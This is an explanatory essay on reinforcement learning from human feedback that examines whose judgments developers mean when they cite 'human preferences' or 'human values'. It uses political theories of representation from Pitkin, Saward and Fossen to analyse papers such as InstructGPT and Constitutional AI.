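# "Human feedback" as a representative claim made by AI developers

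## What is human feedback, and what is political representation?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models on people's judgments of what the models produce. A developer pays raters (also called annotators, labelers or crowdworkers) to compare a model's outputs, then adjusts the model to produce more of what the raters chose. Developers often describe the records of these choices as "human preferences" or "human feedback", which can suggest that a limited number of hired people stand for people at large. Political theorists have long asked when one person or group stands for others and whose agreement that requires, a subject they call political representation.

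### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing. At the end of this stage, the model continues a text more readily than it answers a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, gives an example from an early-stage version of the model Llama 3.1. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and a convention on plant varieties.

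Developers first correct this by training the model to imitate good answers written by people. Such answers are expensive, and for qualities like tone or politeness there is no single correct answer to copy. Developers therefore use comparisons between answers in the next stage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, points out that comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one.

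Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments of several models. The models were asked whether they knew who the South African president was. One replied with only the name Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that recent sources are worth checking. The rater preferred the second answer. The standard procedure records the question, the preferred answer and the rejected one, but not whether the rater cared about accuracy, caution or length.

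A large collection of such records is called preference data. With it the developer trains a reward model, which is typically a language model whose last layer the developer has swapped for one that outputs a single number. The reward model takes in a question and an answer and returns a score. To get from choices to scores, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, long before anyone had a language model to train:

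P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and the function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability that a rater picks A is one half when the scores are equal, and it approaches 1 as A's lead over B grows. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied the formula to people's choices between pairs of short video clips. It compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. Because the prediction depends only on the gap, adding ten to every score would leave every probability the same, so a score of 5 has no meaning by itself.

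Suppose three raters compare answers A and B, two of them choose A, and d is the gap r(A) − r(B). If the raters choose independently, the formula gives these three choices a probability of σ(d) × σ(d) × (1 − σ(d)). Fitting the model means finding the d that maximizes this product, a procedure called maximum likelihood estimation. The product is largest when σ(d) = 2/3, the share of raters who chose A. The odds in favor of A are then two to one, so e^d = 2, and d is ln 2, or about 0.69. A real reward model fits one set of parameters to many pairs at once, so its gap for any single pair will only roughly match this value.

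In the last stage, the main model writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the model moves far from its starting point. The reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, so without the penalty, training can raise scores without improving the answers. Some developers now use direct preference optimization, which relies on the same Bradley–Terry formula but adjusts the main model directly from the preference data, without a separate reward model. When there is a reward model, the raters' choices affect training far beyond the pairs they saw, because the reward model scores answers that no rater read.

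### Who judged

The formula contains a score for A and a score for B, but no term for the person who chose between them. As Liu and colleagues explain, a developer who uses it assumes that all raters share one underlying set of preferences, so that a choice carries the same information whoever made it. In the example of the three raters, the fitted gap is 0.69 whether the third rater misread the question or understood it and had a considered objection to A that a third of the public would share. The 2017 work on video clips allowed for raters who err at a constant rate, but that allowance also treats a dissenting choice as an error.

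One amendment proposed by statisticians gives each rater a multiplier, β, so that the probability of choosing A becomes σ(β(r(A) − r(B))). If A scores 0.69 higher than B, a rater whose β is 1 picks A two times in three, a rater whose β is 2 picks it four times in five, and a rater whose β is 0 picks it half the time. This is an improvement if raters differ mainly in care or expertise. It helps much less if they differ in what they want, because there is still only one scale of scores, and a rater with different wishes appears unreliable on it.

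Further variants estimate separate scores for individuals or groups. A developer who uses them must choose whether to aim for the average rater's preferences, a particular group's, each user's own, or some compromise that nobody finds too bad. Liu and colleagues regard this choice, more than fitting a richer model, as the central difficulty. They also warn that a developer who ignores differences in people's preferences may produce a model that suits the intended population poorly.

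AI models now give much of the feedback, although human judgments remain in use. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a judgment from a model costs less than a cent, while one from a person costs a dollar or more. Developers also use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good answer, alongside pairwise preferences. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes the two as the dominant forms of supervision for tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically.

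This statistical work does not settle what a rater's judgment should count as. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) finds three answers in the technical literature, mostly unstated. Raters may extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider, in which case the developer is free to overrule them. They may supply evidence about some fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have some authority over how the model behaves because they represent the wider population; Coyne likens a body of such raters to a "mini-legislature". The same choice between the same two answers could be any of these. An act of representation involves more than a person making a choice, and political theorists disagree about what more it involves.

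### Pitkin's account

Most modern discussion of political representation starts from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). In its simplest form, she defines representing as making present again, so that people who are absent from the place of decision are in some sense there. Pitkin distinguished different views of what this means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains them and the standard that goes with each.

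She called one view formalistic because it concerns the arrangements around a representative, not the representative's conduct. It has two parts. Authorization is how someone gains the standing to act for others, such as through an election or an appointment. Accountability is the power of the represented to sanction the representative afterwards or make her respond to them. In an ordinary election, the same voters put a member into office and later decide whether to keep her there. But one can know that a member won her seat fairly and could lose it next year without knowing whether she does the job well.

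Pitkin's other major distinction is between acting for people and standing for them. A lawyer who negotiates a settlement acts for her client, while a flag stands for a country without doing anything. Pitkin divides standing for others into two kinds. In descriptive representation, the representative resembles the represented, as a scoop of grain from a ship's hold resembles the cargo, and the test is how accurate the resemblance is. In symbolic representation, such as by a flag or a monarch, the test is whether the represented accept the symbol as theirs. Pitkin herself emphasized a demanding version of acting for others, "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them".

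A representative can pass one of these tests and fail another. A panel of citizens drawn by lot may closely resemble the population in age, income and opinion, but the population can't vote it out. A member of parliament may have almost nothing in common with her constituents and still serve them very well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pitkin never quite explained how the views fit together. People who disagree about whether someone is "really" representative are often applying different tests.

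### Representatives whom nobody elected

Authorization and accountability are easiest to find in a legislature with constituencies and regular elections. Much of what now looks like representation happens outside such legislatures. International bodies, corporations and non-governmental organizations (NGOs) press for policies on behalf of people who never voted for them, and lobbyists sometimes write the exact text of legislation. The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld pointed to two cases that fit the electoral model poorly: the delegates whom dictatorships send to the United Nations and the NGOs that speak for prisoners of war.

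The citizens of a dictatorship did not choose their delegate to an international body and cannot dismiss him, so by the standard of democratic authorization he does not represent them. Yet the other delegations treat his vote as his country's, and it counts in the result. He does represent the government that appointed him, but the seat belongs to the country, and what he agrees to can bind people who had no part in sending him. An account on which he is not a representative at all does not explain why his votes and agreements have these effects.

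The difficulty is almost the reverse with prisoners of war. They cannot hold an election in the camp to choose an NGO, and some may not know that anyone is speaking for them. Yet few people would conclude that the NGO should keep quiet. The lack of authorization seems to be a serious complaint against the delegate, but not much of one against the NGO. So it helps to ask separately whether someone is functioning as a representative and whether they have any right to, two questions that elections tend to merge.

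Two theories from 2006 define representation without requiring elections. In *The Representative Claim*, Saward (2006) argues that representation is a claim somebody makes rather than a fact that an election produces. The maker of the claim presents a person or thing to an audience as standing for others. Members of the audience may accept the claim, reject it or turn it against its maker, and Saward holds that no claim is ever immune to such challenges. Rehfeld (2006) argues that a person becomes a representative when a relevant audience recognizes her as one, regardless of how she gained the position or whether it is just that she holds it.

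Three different acts can each be taken for "agreeing to be represented". One is authorization, in which people give someone standing to speak for them before she says anything. For example, tenants in an apartment block with a broken boiler might hold a meeting and vote to send one of them, Maria, to the landlord.

Now suppose there was no meeting. Maria writes to the landlord on her own initiative, saying that the tenants want the heating repaired before the hallway is repainted, and she pins a copy beside the mailboxes. Neighbors who tell her she has it right are accepting her claim, while the one who writes "not in my name" across the bottom is rejecting it. Acceptance in this sense is a response to a claim, so it can come only after the claim is made, and it comes from the people Maria says she is speaking for.

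The landlord recognizes her as the tenants' representative if he answers her letter, arranges to meet her and treats what she says as the tenants' position. He is not a tenant and needs no tenant's permission to do this. If the aim is to get the boiler repaired, his recognition may matter more to the outcome than what her neighbors think.

Any of these acts can happen without the others. The tenants may vote unanimously for Maria, and the landlord may still refuse to see her. Or he may bargain with her even though nobody sent her and the neighbors never saw the copy of her letter, so they had no chance to say yes or no to it.

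## What have developers said their raters' judgments stand for?

Developers who train models on raters' choices have been inconsistent about whom those choices represent. Between 2017 and 2022, they variously attributed the choices to the contractors who made them, the researchers who wrote the instructions, the users of a model and humans in general, sometimes all in one paper. They used the broader terms mostly in titles, abstracts and closing remarks, and the narrower ones when describing their methods.

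### From video clips to summaries

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, by Paul Christiano and colleagues at the AI developers OpenAI and DeepMind, uses "human preferences" for the choices of both contractors and the researchers themselves, though its abstract specifies "(non-expert) human preferences". The team trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. For most tasks, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips of the agents, spending three to five seconds on each pair. But a member of the research team judged the clips for two of the robot tasks because time was short, and the team gave all the feedback for a few new behaviors, such as a simulated robot's backflip.

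Here the word "human" mainly distinguished people from software. Christiano and colleagues also ran the tasks with a program that always chose the clip with the higher score, and compared the results with those from people's choices. Most of the tasks had a known score, which the researchers hid from the agent so they could check whether people's choices had taught it the task. It hardly mattered who made the choices, since anyone helping an agent win at Pong would want it to score points. In their final paragraph, the researchers expressed a long-term hope that powerful systems would work "in the service of complex human values", but games with a known score could not have tested this.

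Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to written language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained models to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. They bought the comparisons from Scale AI, a data-labeling company, and taught its workers the task with written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had made themselves. For the cheerful stories, they instructed raters to choose "the most positive and happy continuation". A rater who liked gloomy stories had to set that preference aside, so the "preference" in the data was a judgment about which text best fitted the instruction.

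The researchers had more trouble with the summaries. Raters chose the model's summary over one written by a person for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles, but the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the original. Copied sentences are easy to check and usually accurate, and the researchers suspected that some raters were looking for little besides copying. They concluded that the raters' "notion of quality" differed from the one they wanted the model to learn. When choosing the best of four texts, two researchers agreed about 60% of the time, while a researcher and a rater agreed only about 40% of the time. Random guesses would agree 25% of the time.

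Ziegler and colleagues concluded that it was "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same workforce that had trained it, because the raters' approval would not show that the model did what the researchers cared about. Their title refers to "Human Preferences", but they judged the raters' choices against their own standard.

Several of the same people then tried to bring the raters closer to that standard. The abstract of *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes training a model "to optimize for human preferences". The methods section defines the task as producing summaries that are "as good as possible, according to our judgments". The researchers could not make enough comparisons themselves, so they wrote that "we hire labelers to do the comparisons for us". They trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored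 how often the raters agreed with them. By the end, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with one another (73%).

Stiennon and colleagues write "our labelers" in some places and "humans" in others when they report results. The caption of their main chart refers to how often "humans prefer our models' summaries", and in the acknowledgments they thank 36 of the contractors by name. In a closing discussion of social effects, they describe their motive as aligning algorithms with "the designer's preferences", and soon afterwards they hope for systems better aligned with "what humans care about".

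"Learning to summarize from human feedback" treats deciding what makes a good summary as fairly straightforward. For tasks on which people disagree about how a model should behave, it says that researchers' labels are probably not an appropriate gold standard. It recommends that in later work, members of the affected groups should help define good behavior and be among the hired raters. The paper's own raters applied the researchers' standard.

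### InstructGPT's disclaimer

OpenAI gave the clearest statement of whose preferences went into a model in its work on InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained to follow written instructions. In the abstract of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) refer first to "user intent" and at the end to "human intent". In the introduction, they write more specifically that the procedure aligns the model with what "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" said they preferred, and not with human values in some wider sense.

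"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" has a section called "Who are we aligning to?", which notes that the literature often uses the terms "human preferences" and "human values", then explains where the paper's own data came from. About 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, wrote sample answers and compared the model's outputs. Researchers at OpenAI wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases, so their preferences shaped the data too. The prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers, whose interests could differ from those of their own users. The customers were not typical of people who use language models, let alone of everyone the models affect. OpenAI had admitted most of them from a waitlist that began with its own employees.

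For their judgments to stand for "user intent", the contractors also had to infer what other people wanted. They had not written most of the prompts they judged, and usually could not see what the customer wanted the answer for. Ouyang and colleagues give "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" as an illustrative prompt. A contractor might favor five brisk tips when the person asking had hoped for something more sympathetic. The researchers asked the contractors to make this inference, and acknowledged that they might get it wrong.

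Some evidence suggests that the results did not depend on the particular contractors who supplied the training data. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors, without a screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. They also divided the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the omitted group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. Both tests concern people OpenAI hired for the same sort of work. The researchers called for more study of wider groups of users and of questions on which people disagree.

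Only one contractor judged most of the comparisons that Ouyang and colleagues collected, so their data could not reveal much about disagreement. When several contractors judged the same comparison, they agreed about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the average preference may be the wrong target when raters disagree, for instance when a text particularly affects a minority group, whose views might deserve more weight. They say they are not claiming that the researchers, the contractors or the customers are "the right source of preferences". They think no single system could match everyone's preferences at once, and no process would produce trade-offs that everyone endorsed.

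Coyne classifies InstructGPT as a case in which raters extend the developer's judgment, relying on the researchers' statement that "we are aligning to our preferences". That is a fair reading of how they managed the work, but just before that statement they said they were also aligning to the contractors' preferences. Coyne also points out that the contractors received little guidance about whose standards to use. One instruction was to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without specifying whether to apply company policy, their own sense of those words or the standards of some community. Readers of the paper may thus have had a clearer account of whose preferences counted than the contractors did.

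### "Human values" and AI feedback

A month after the InstructGPT paper, researchers at Anthropic, another AI developer, made the opposite choice of words. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) puts one summary of its findings under a heading that begins "Alignment with Human Values". The summary says that training on human feedback made small models worse at many tasks but left larger ones as good or better, and that it could be combined with training in programming or summarization. These findings concern performance on tests, not what people value. The researchers seem to use "human values" to mean the qualities they trained for, helpfulness and harmlessness.

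The researchers did not define helpfulness or harmlessness. They explain that they wanted to evaluate a training technique, so they mostly let "our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". For helpfulness, raters brought their own tasks to the model and chose the better of two answers at each turn. For harmlessness, raters tried to provoke the model, for example by asking it to help plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful of two answers. The researchers call both collections human-preference datasets, although raters in the second chose the answer the model should avoid.

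Bai and colleagues credit their main results to "crowdworker preferences", a much narrower phrase than the one in their heading. They report that crowdworkers preferred the model's answers to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, but warn that this may not hold for real-world tasks. Coyne treats their raters as sources of evidence, partly because the researchers hoped that varied contributors would provide some "wisdom of the crowd". Letting crowdworkers interpret a word is a reasonable way to test a technique, but it gives no reason to think that these crowdworkers were entitled to settle the word's meaning for others, and the researchers did not say that they were. They suggested that "a larger set of societal stakeholders" might have a say in how developers create such data.

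OpenAI and Anthropic used similar methods, and both relied on hired raters. OpenAI declined to call the result alignment with human values, while Anthropic used that phrase in a heading. The difference in wording can't have come from the data alone.

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) titled their report on Meta's new family of models *Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models*, using neither "human preferences" nor "human feedback". Others have since described the models in such terms. *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* (2025), which concerns using language models to sort texts by the United Nations' development goals, describes Llama 2's training as "aligning them closely with human preferences in terms of helpfulness and safety". Readers can't learn from that description which humans made the comparisons.

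By then developers had begun to replace some raters with models. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers used a model's judgments, guided by a list of written principles, for harmlessness, and kept crowdworkers' comparisons for helpfulness. The paper's full title ends with "Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which accurately describes the part of the work given to the model.

It is less obvious whose views an AI judgment reflects. Coyne argues that the developers express some of their own preferences when they choose the principles. The model then interprets the principles in a given case using patterns in its original training text, which may reflect community standards, moral reasoning or both. In some variants, people outside the company have more of a role. In Collective Constitutional AI, a group chosen to be representative writes the principles, and in Inverse Constitutional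 AI, a model extracts them from raters' choices. In most of these arrangements, it matters more who wrote the principles than who the raters are.

### How common the wide wording is

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) surveys how researchers write about values. The team started from four influential papers: the 2017 work on video clips, the InstructGPT paper, and two from Anthropic, one on its helpful and harmless assistant and an earlier one on language assistants. They searched a database for papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these four, ranked the 576 results by number of citations, and kept 94 after discarding those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Two of five coders, all team members, read each paper and answered 13 questions about it.

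In 79% of the papers, the researchers neither defined nor described what they meant by human values. In 82% they used preferences as a stand-in for values, and in only 9% did they base values on principles. In 91% they named no specific group of humans whose values a model should follow.

The coders did not always agree, and the survey gives four measures of this for each question. The simplest is the share of papers on which two coders gave the same answer. Another is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

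κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

| Finding in Smart and colleagues | Share of papers | Agreement between coders | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.54 |
| Used preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Named no specific group of humans | 91% | 80% and 87%, on two related questions | 0.30 on both |
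| Did not define or describe values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Did not give the number of raters | 77% of papers with human raters | 64% | 0.06 |

A kappa as low as 0.30 is compatible with an agreement rate of 87% when nearly all the answers are the same. Two coders who each marked nine papers in ten at random as naming no group would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of papers. An agreement rate of 87% is only a little better than that, and gives a kappa of about 0.28. So the survey is fairly good evidence that most of these papers name no group, and weaker evidence about which ones do.

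The result on the number of raters is much less secure, since the coders agreed on it barely more often than they would have by chance. The figures are also inconsistent. Smart and colleagues report that only 29 of the 94 papers gave a number, and that 77% of the papers with human raters did not. But even if all 94 papers had used human raters, only 69% would lack a number. The researchers may have counted some papers twice, because their charts add together all the coders' answers, but they do not explain the discrepancy. They also report average agreement of around 85%, although the 15 rates they list average about 70%.

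The larger findings also have limitations. The coders added the question about defining values after a first reading showed them how few papers did so. They also kept only papers in which value alignment was a central concern, and these were the most likely to use broad language. The percentages describe frequently cited research up to 2024, and may not hold for companies' product documents or for work on human feedback as a whole.

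Smart and colleagues infer from the absence of named groups that researchers assume values to be universal. Some may, but others were setting the question aside. In a 2018 proposal that the survey quotes, Jan Leike and colleagues called their approach "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided that they could supply enough feedback. In a 2023 paper, also quoted there, Collin Burns and colleagues assume that researchers need not solve "hard philosophical questions of human values" before aligning a very capable model. Researchers can describe a method that would work with anyone's preferences without claiming that everyone shares the preferences used so far.

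The survey also shows that researchers kept talking about values as models took over raters' work. Smart and colleagues describe a trend toward "alignment without humans", in which researchers treat people as too expensive, too slow or too unreliable to consult about their own preferences. In one 2024 paper they quote, the researchers write that language models "can achieve value alignment by themselves" and so come to follow societal norms.

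According to Smart and colleagues, who cite an account by one of them, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because of the company's claim that Constitutional AI is value-aligned. They add that nobody had independently evaluated Anthropic's approach.

### From "our labelers" to "human values"

The developers' phrases can be put in rough order, according to how far each reaches beyond the choices that raters actually made.

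| Wording | Where it appears | Whose judgments it refers to, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| "preferred by our labelers", "crowdworker preferences" | Stiennon and colleagues; Bai and colleagues | The hired raters, in the comparisons they made |
| "our judgments", "the designer's preferences" | Stiennon and colleagues | The developer, whose standard the raters applied |
| "mostly our labelers and researchers" | Ouyang and colleagues | Both groups, as a source of preferences for the whole model |
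| "user intent" | Ouyang and colleagues | The people who wrote the prompts |
| "human preferences", "human feedback" | Titles or abstracts of Christiano and colleagues, Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues, among others | Either some humans or humans in general |
| "human intent", "what humans care about" | Ouyang and colleagues; Stiennon and colleagues | Humans in general |
| "human values" | Christiano and colleagues, as a hope; Bai and colleagues, in a heading | Humans in general, and what matters to them beyond any particular choice |

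From the top of the table to the bottom, developers make claims about larger groups of people, and what they attribute to those people changes from a choice between two texts to something much more lasting, such as values. Anyone with the data can count the choices to verify that labelers preferred one summary to another. Concluding that humans prefer it also requires knowing something about people nobody asked. A claim about human values further requires assuming that a choice made for pay and under instructions reveals what a person values. That assumption is doubtful for a rater told to pick the happiest continuation of a story.

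"Human preferences" belongs in the middle because it is ambiguous. In 2017 it mostly meant that people rather than software made the choices, but it can also mean that the choices are those of people at large. A developer who uses the phrase may or may not be claiming anything about people at large. This matters because, according to Coyne, a developer who publicly credits raters with independent judgment or authority while keeping control of the standards may appear to have passed them part of the responsibility for what the model does, when most of it remains with the developer.

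## Who is claimed to be represented?

When a developer reports training a model on "human preferences", readers don't know which humans the developer means. Saward's theory of the representative claim can be used to ask, because it separates five things that the developer's phrase combines. He set out the theory in a 2006 article and developed it in a 2010 book, both called *The Representative Claim*.

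### The five parts of a claim

Saward's usual example is a member of parliament who offers herself to her constituency as the embodiment of its interests. She is the maker of the claim because she asserts it. She is also its subject, Saward's term for the person or thing that the maker puts forward as standing for others. The object is what she says she stands for, the constituency's interests as she describes them. The referent is the people in the constituency, regardless of how anyone describes them. The audience is whoever she offers the claim to, in this case the same people.

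The audience for a representative claim is often different from the represented. Saward (2006), in *Representation*, a book chapter on environmental politics, gives the example of a green party that presents itself to governments, the media and the public as the protector of endangered species. The party is both the maker and the subject of the claim. The object is the species' interests as the party understands them, and the referent is the animals, which are not part of the audience.

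The maker and the subject of a claim can also differ. In 2004 the singer Bono said that he represented many people in Africa who had "no voice at all", and admitted that they hadn't asked him to. He was both the maker and the subject of that claim. But Saward also imagines someone else telling Western politicians that Bono symbolizes the needs of indebted countries. In that case Bono is only the subject, and he might not know about the claim.

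Saward distinguishes the referent, the people being represented, from the object, which is a portrait of them. Any portrait is selective. His example in *What's going on in representation?* is a politician who speaks for "hard-pressed hard-working families". She mentions her constituents' families, their work and the pressures on them, but leaves out their leisure, health and resilience. Another politician could describe the same people as patriots, or as angry. Saward argues that nobody can simply "read off" what a constituency wants, so a representative has to interpret, or "read in", its interests. The portrait may not convince anyone. At the 2005 British general election, the Conservative leader Michael Howard depicted the public as deeply concerned about immigration, but Saward judges that the vote did not bear this out.

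The philosopher Thomas Fossen thinks that Saward's scheme needs one more term. In *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, he compares two ways a lawyer represents her client. She acts for him before the court, and in her closing statement she portrays him as an innocent bystander. Acting for someone involves two parties, while a portrayal has the form "x represents y as z". Here y is the client, the referent, and z is "an innocent bystander", which Fossen calls the characterization. The object is the client as an innocent bystander, which combines the referent and the characterization. A juror can accept that she is the man's lawyer and still think her description of him is false.

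### "The model was trained on human preferences"

Saward's examples come from politics, but his five parts can also be applied to the sentence "the model was trained on human preferences". The maker is usually the developer, although the sentence doesn't mention one. Outsiders can also be makers, for instance when they describe a company's model in broader terms than the company used. The object is humans, whom the maker characterizes as having preferences that a model can learn from. The referent is some actual set of people, and the audience is anyone the maker presents the sentence to.

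In Saward's sense, the subject of a representative claim is whatever the maker presents as standing for the humans. Here it could be at least four things: the raters, the dataset, the reward model or the finished model.

If the subject is the raters, the developer is presenting some people as standing for others. A critic can ask who the raters are, who chose them and what instructions they had. The raters can also reject the role. One who picked the happiest continuation of a story because the instructions told her to might well say that she was not speaking for anyone, even herself. Saward, in *Liminal representation*, adds that makers of claims portray the subject selectively, as they do the represented. People who present the education campaigner Malala Yousafzai as standing for a cause emphasize the qualities that support the claim. A developer who describes raters as "humans" emphasizes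 a quality they share with everybody and leaves out that they worked for pay, under instructions and often in English.

A dataset is more like an opinion poll than a delegate, who could object to the role or change her mind. A critic would therefore ask whether the dataset is accurate and up to date, and might also ask what it omits, since it usually records a rater's choice but not the reason for it.

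The claim becomes larger if its subject is the reward model, because a reward model scores answers that no rater has read. The developer is then claiming to know what people would choose in cases they were never shown. A critic can test this by collecting new choices and checking how often the reward model predicts them. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT with contractors whose choices it had left out of the training, but they belonged to the same workforce as the contractors whose choices it had used. To support a claim about humans in general, the test would have to include people outside that workforce.

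When the subject is the finished model, the developer is claiming that the model's behavior is what people want. This claim is the hardest to credit to the raters, because the model's behavior also depends on the text it was first trained on and on how heavily the developer penalized it for moving away from that starting point. It also matters most to the public, because people use the finished model and almost never see the other three subjects. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the next. A developer could have an accurate record of careful raters' choices and still release a model that few people like.

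Saward's definition of a representative claim includes claims "to know what represents" the interests of others, so a developer can make one without writing anything like "we represent you", which developers rarely do. He says that claim-makers can express such claims in many ways, including by claiming to know the wants of animals or to symbolize preferences. A developer that says its reward model has learned what people want is claiming to know what represents their wishes, even if it would deny speaking for them.

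According to Fossen, the political theorist Howard Schweber argues that Saward and others define representation so broadly that the concept has no practical meaning. Fossen agrees that any account of acting for others needs limits, but still thinks it is useful to notice that people in politics portray one another all the time. If he is right, a developer can portray humanity in a sentence about training data without anyone taking on the role of humanity's representative.

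### Which humans?

The word "human" could refer to at least six groups, and developers' phrases support some better than others.

| Group | Wording that supports it | Actual people behind it |
|---|---|---|
| The raters | "our labelers", "crowdworker preferences" | A workforce the developer can list, such as InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors |
| The product's users | "user intent" | Everyone who writes a prompt, including people who started after the training |
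| A national public | The name of a country, or "the public" | That country's residents or citizens |
| Humanity | "human values", "what humans care about" | Everyone alive, and perhaps people not yet born |
| An idealized reasonable person | "helpful", "harmless" or "good", without saying to whom | Nobody in particular |
| The developer | "our judgments", "the designer's preferences" | The researchers who wrote the instructions |

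By itself, the phrase "human preferences" fits every row, since raters, users and researchers are all human. The first row is the most literal reading, because the raters at least made the choices in the data. Even that reading is uncertain, since the raters may have been applying someone else's standard.

Users are a loosely defined group that can include both a developer's customers and the people who use those customers' products. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) starts from a wider group, a "stakeholder population" of everyone an AI system will affect. This includes people who never write a prompt, such as a job applicant whose letter an employer has a model summarize. The paper regards stakeholders' preferences as the ones that would ideally count, then lists where researchers have found their raters, mostly through online labor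 markets such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork and companies such as Scale AI.

None of the developers' usual phrases mentions a country, so a reader who thinks of a national public is usually making that assumption herself. The raters' locations would rarely justify it, since a workforce spread across continents, like InstructGPT's, doesn't resemble the public of any one country.

A court may ask what an idealized reasonable person would have done without supposing that such a person exists. A rater who has to decide whether an answer is harmless, and has no instructions about whose standards to use, may well imagine a similar person. Different raters may imagine different people. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" could mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. The reward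 model will combine their choices as if they had all answered the same question.

The last row is unusual because the maker of the claim is also its referent. When a research team trains raters to reproduce its own judgments and then says that the model reflects human preferences, the statement isn't false, but few readers would guess that the preferences are the team's own.

### Humans as one body

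The boldest of the six readings treats humans as a single body with a single set of preferences. Saward would call this body an object, and he would expect the claim to do more than describe people who already saw themselves that way. He quotes the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who wrote that it is about as true to say that the spokesperson creates the group as that the group creates the spokesperson. Saward accepts that there is always a referent and that people exist before anyone speaks for them, but they may not see themselves as a group with shared interests until someone describes them as one. One of his examples is Karl Marx, who presented the working class to its would-be members as the symbol of a revolutionary future.

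The standard method of training a reward model also models a group, since its formula has no term for the individual rater. Suppose three raters compare three answers, A, B and C, two at a time. The first rater ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle, which a single scale of scores can't express. Each answer wins three comparisons and loses three, so the best fit gives all of them the same score. The reward model then predicts even odds for every pair, as if the "human" were indifferent among three answers that every rater ranked.

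Real data seldom form such a neat circle, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that there is a more basic problem, which is that some raters have no preference until they are asked for one. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who were asked the same political question twice, months apart, answered nearly at random. Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference on the spot, and that the wording of the question affects the result. For example, people choose differently when they read of a 90% survival rate than when they read of a 10% mortality rate.

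Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar inconsistency in two datasets of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. When they left out the least consistent raters, the majority's verdict on what was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. A statement about what "humans" consider harmful can therefore depend a good deal on which raters researchers keep.

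They think raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another, and in such cases the single "human" may be a fair approximation. Saward also accepts that some portrayals of the represented are better than others. In his chapter on environmental politics, he writes that the reality of the referent limits what people can say about it, and he treats broad agreement among scientists as a strong sign that a description is valid.

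Saward and Ghafouri's team differ on how much a better procedure could achieve. Ghafouri's team treats much of the inconsistency in feedback as a measurement problem that better questions and checks could fix. Saward thinks that describing what people want always involves interpretation. Ghafouri's team seems right about comparisons between two summaries when one contains a factual error. But on a question where people hold firm and opposed views, such as how a model should discuss abortion, better measurement would describe the disagreement more exactly without producing a single human preference.

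The word "feedback" makes the developer's interpretation easy to overlook. The developer chooses the prompts, writes the instructions, decides how many answers to show and fits the formula, but "human feedback" suggests a signal that people send and the developer picks up. The political theorist John Dryzek used the same word when he wanted people to heed the "feedback signals" that come from nature. Saward replied that this was a metaphor from electronics, and that Dryzek's listener was too passive, as if the meaning arrived complete and only had to be received.

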